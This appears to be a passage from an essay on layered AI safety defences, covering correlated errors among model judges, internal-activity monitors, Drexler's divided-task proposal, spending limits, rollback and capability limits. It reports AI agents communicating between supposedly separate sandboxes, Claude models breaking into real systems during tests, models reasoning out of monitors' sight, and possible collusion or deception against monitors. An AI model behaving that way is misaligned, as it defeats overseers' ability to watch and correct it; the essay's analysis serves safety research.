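*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

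Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors always coincide. By the paper's formula, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would.

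A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows what such a correlation could do to a pair of safety layers. If the layers fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation ρ (rho), then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The earlier example, with a tenth of failures shared, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. If the correlation were 0.56, two layers that each fail 1 time in 100 would fail together 0.56% of the time, 56 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The second layer would cut the risk by less than half. This estimate is rough because the 0.56 figure comes from models that were wrong about 8% of the time, and rarer failures may overlap more or less.

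Failures may overlap more in unusual situations. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Their failures coincided most on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. A safety layer mostly handles unusual cases, so an average correlation may make it look more independent than it is.

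Adding models can make the result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Choosing models from different companies seems to help less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

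Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07, which is some support for using a weaker model as a reviewer, since it may make different mistakes from the model it reviews. But weaker models make more mistakes. On one dataset, a mixed panel of eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. On another, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

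### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor could also use evidence other than what the model writes. Most monitors read the model's writing, including its reasoning, so they all become less useful if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

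This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, changed its priorities during 2026. The team had long aimed to fully explain how the networks work. It now focuses on research that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

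Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be valuable as an additional layer if they catch cases that other monitors miss.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a first indication of whether they would. They compared models' written verdicts on factual claims with *probes*, simple programs that read the verdict from a model's internal activity. Two models' written verdicts both accepted a false claim 13.3% of the time, while two probes did so 9.1% of the time. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts. But the comparison was between pairs of probes and pairs of written verdicts, and a developer who runs both kinds of monitor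 needs to know how often a probe and a text monitor miss the same thing.

Internal monitors also depend on misbehaviour leaving a recognisable trace. Dung and Mai warn that a model that became deceptive early in training might mislead such techniques, and that training a model against its internal signals could teach it to deceive better. Developers would therefore have to be careful about using a monitor's outputs in training if they want to keep it as a separate layer of protection.

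### Dividing the work so that no single AI needs trust

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that even AI far more capable than people could be safe to use if no single system controlled a whole task. The work would have four parts:

- *Proposing.* AI models compete to write plans and to criticise one another's plans.
- *Choosing.* People decide, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.
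- *Carrying out.* Specialised agents do the work in small steps, with budgets and deadlines.
- *Overseeing.* Other AI systems check progress and report to people, who can change the plan.

The AI systems could collude against the people, but Drexler argues that designers can make this very difficult. Collusion is harder among many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, especially if they communicate only through narrow channels, make one-off decisions, and know little about their wider situation. It is harder still if a single honest system can expose the others. Drexler thinks designers would want most of these features anyway, because using varied critics improves the answers.

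The argument gives a good reason not to assume that advanced AI systems will inevitably collude. But critics that all share a blind spot can let a bad plan through without colluding. The measurements of shared errors suggest that models from different companies are less varied than the proposal requires.

The conditions also have to hold in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate between separate sandboxes. Drexler could fairly answer that these agents were doing similar work for one company, which is close to what the proposal warns about, but the channels between them were supposed to be closed. Many current agents also work on the same task for hours rather than making one-off decisions.

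One honest critic is enough only if people can tell that it is right. Suppose ten critics each independently raise false objections to 5% of sound plans. About 40% of sound plans will then face at least one false objection, and people will have to decide which objections to believe. This brings back the problem of the unreliable judge. The proposal should work best where people can check an objection, such as a claim that a calculation is wrong.

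### Limits on what an AI can reach

Some protections limit harm even if every reviewer fails to recognise that an action is bad. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day, it cannot lose more than that in a day, however convincing its reasons are.

Relying on a spending limit assumes that the limit is in the right place and that nothing bypasses it. The limit also has to cover all agents combined, because a thousand agents with a $500 daily allowance each could lose $500,000 a day.

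Several layers of protection can be missing at the same time, as they were when Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, and a setup error in the test environment gave the models internet access, so the only protection left was the models' own restraint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

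These failures had different immediate causes, but it would be a mistake to treat them as independent. Testers remove safeguards to see what a model can do, and they do so while giving it dangerous tasks. One layer of protection is therefore more likely to be missing when the others are most needed.

### Undoing the damage

Software engineers often expect some failures and prepare to limit them. Increment's *Everything is broken, and it's okay* recommends isolating suspect parts of a system, cutting off misbehaving processes, and being able to reverse recent changes quickly. It notes that each added control can also fail, but says the trade-off is often worthwhile.

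Reversal is reliable only if a good earlier version exists, the AI could not alter it, and someone notices the problem in time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers an agent's errors after 45, every remaining copy may contain them. Some effects can't be reversed once they leave the system, such as a payment to a thief or the publication of a secret.

Detection and repair limit harm that builds up over time. Knight Capital's faulty code lost about $10 million a minute, so stopping it after five minutes instead of 45 would have saved about $400 million. But they do little against harm that happens all at once or that nobody notices. One of the incidents involving Claude went unnoticed for seven months.

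### Limits on capability and pace

A model that can't carry out a harmful plan is safe even if its reviewer fails. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because of this kind of limit on what the models could do. This protection assumes that tests measure capability accurately, which has become harder, and it ends once developers build a model capable enough to carry out such a plan.

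Developers could limit how capable their systems are, but this would impose what Dung and Mai call a "safety tax", meaning what people give up to make a system safe, including performance. Restricting the world to AI from 2010 would prevent the catastrophes they have in mind, but they think many developers would refuse to give up so much. If only one company holds back, its customers may go to a less careful competitor. A limit on capability therefore depends on other developers accepting it too, or on governments being able to enforce it.

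Slower development may be easier to accept. According to Dung and Mai's analysis, extreme capabilities or a sudden jump in capabilities could defeat at least four of the seven techniques. Developing AI in smaller steps would make sudden jumps less likely, which would remove part of a shared cause of failure instead of adding another safeguard with the same weakness. But this works only if small steps produce small gains in capability, and a modest change in training could still produce a large one.

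### Alignment of the strong model

If the strong model has no tendency to cause serious harm, a failed reviewer matters much less, just as a bug in BubbleSort does no damage while ComplexFastSort works correctly. Having such a model is probably the most valuable protection when everything else fails, because it does not depend on catching harmful behavior.

Relying on the strong model's alignment assumes that good behaviour in training carries over to new situations, an assumption that six of the seven techniques share. The evidence that the model is aligned also comes largely from tests and monitors. If a monitor has been missing misbehaviour, developers have lost a layer of protection and some of their reason to believe the strong model is aligned.

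A reviewer and the strong model it watches may share a flaw, especially if the same company trained both with similar data and methods. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being disloyal, and a tenth of that chance comes from a training flaw that would affect both. If the developer discovers that the reviewer is disloyal, the chance that the strong model is also disloyal rises from 1% to about 11%. The estimate of P(harm if trust fails) should use the 11% figure, because it covers only cases where the reviewer has failed.
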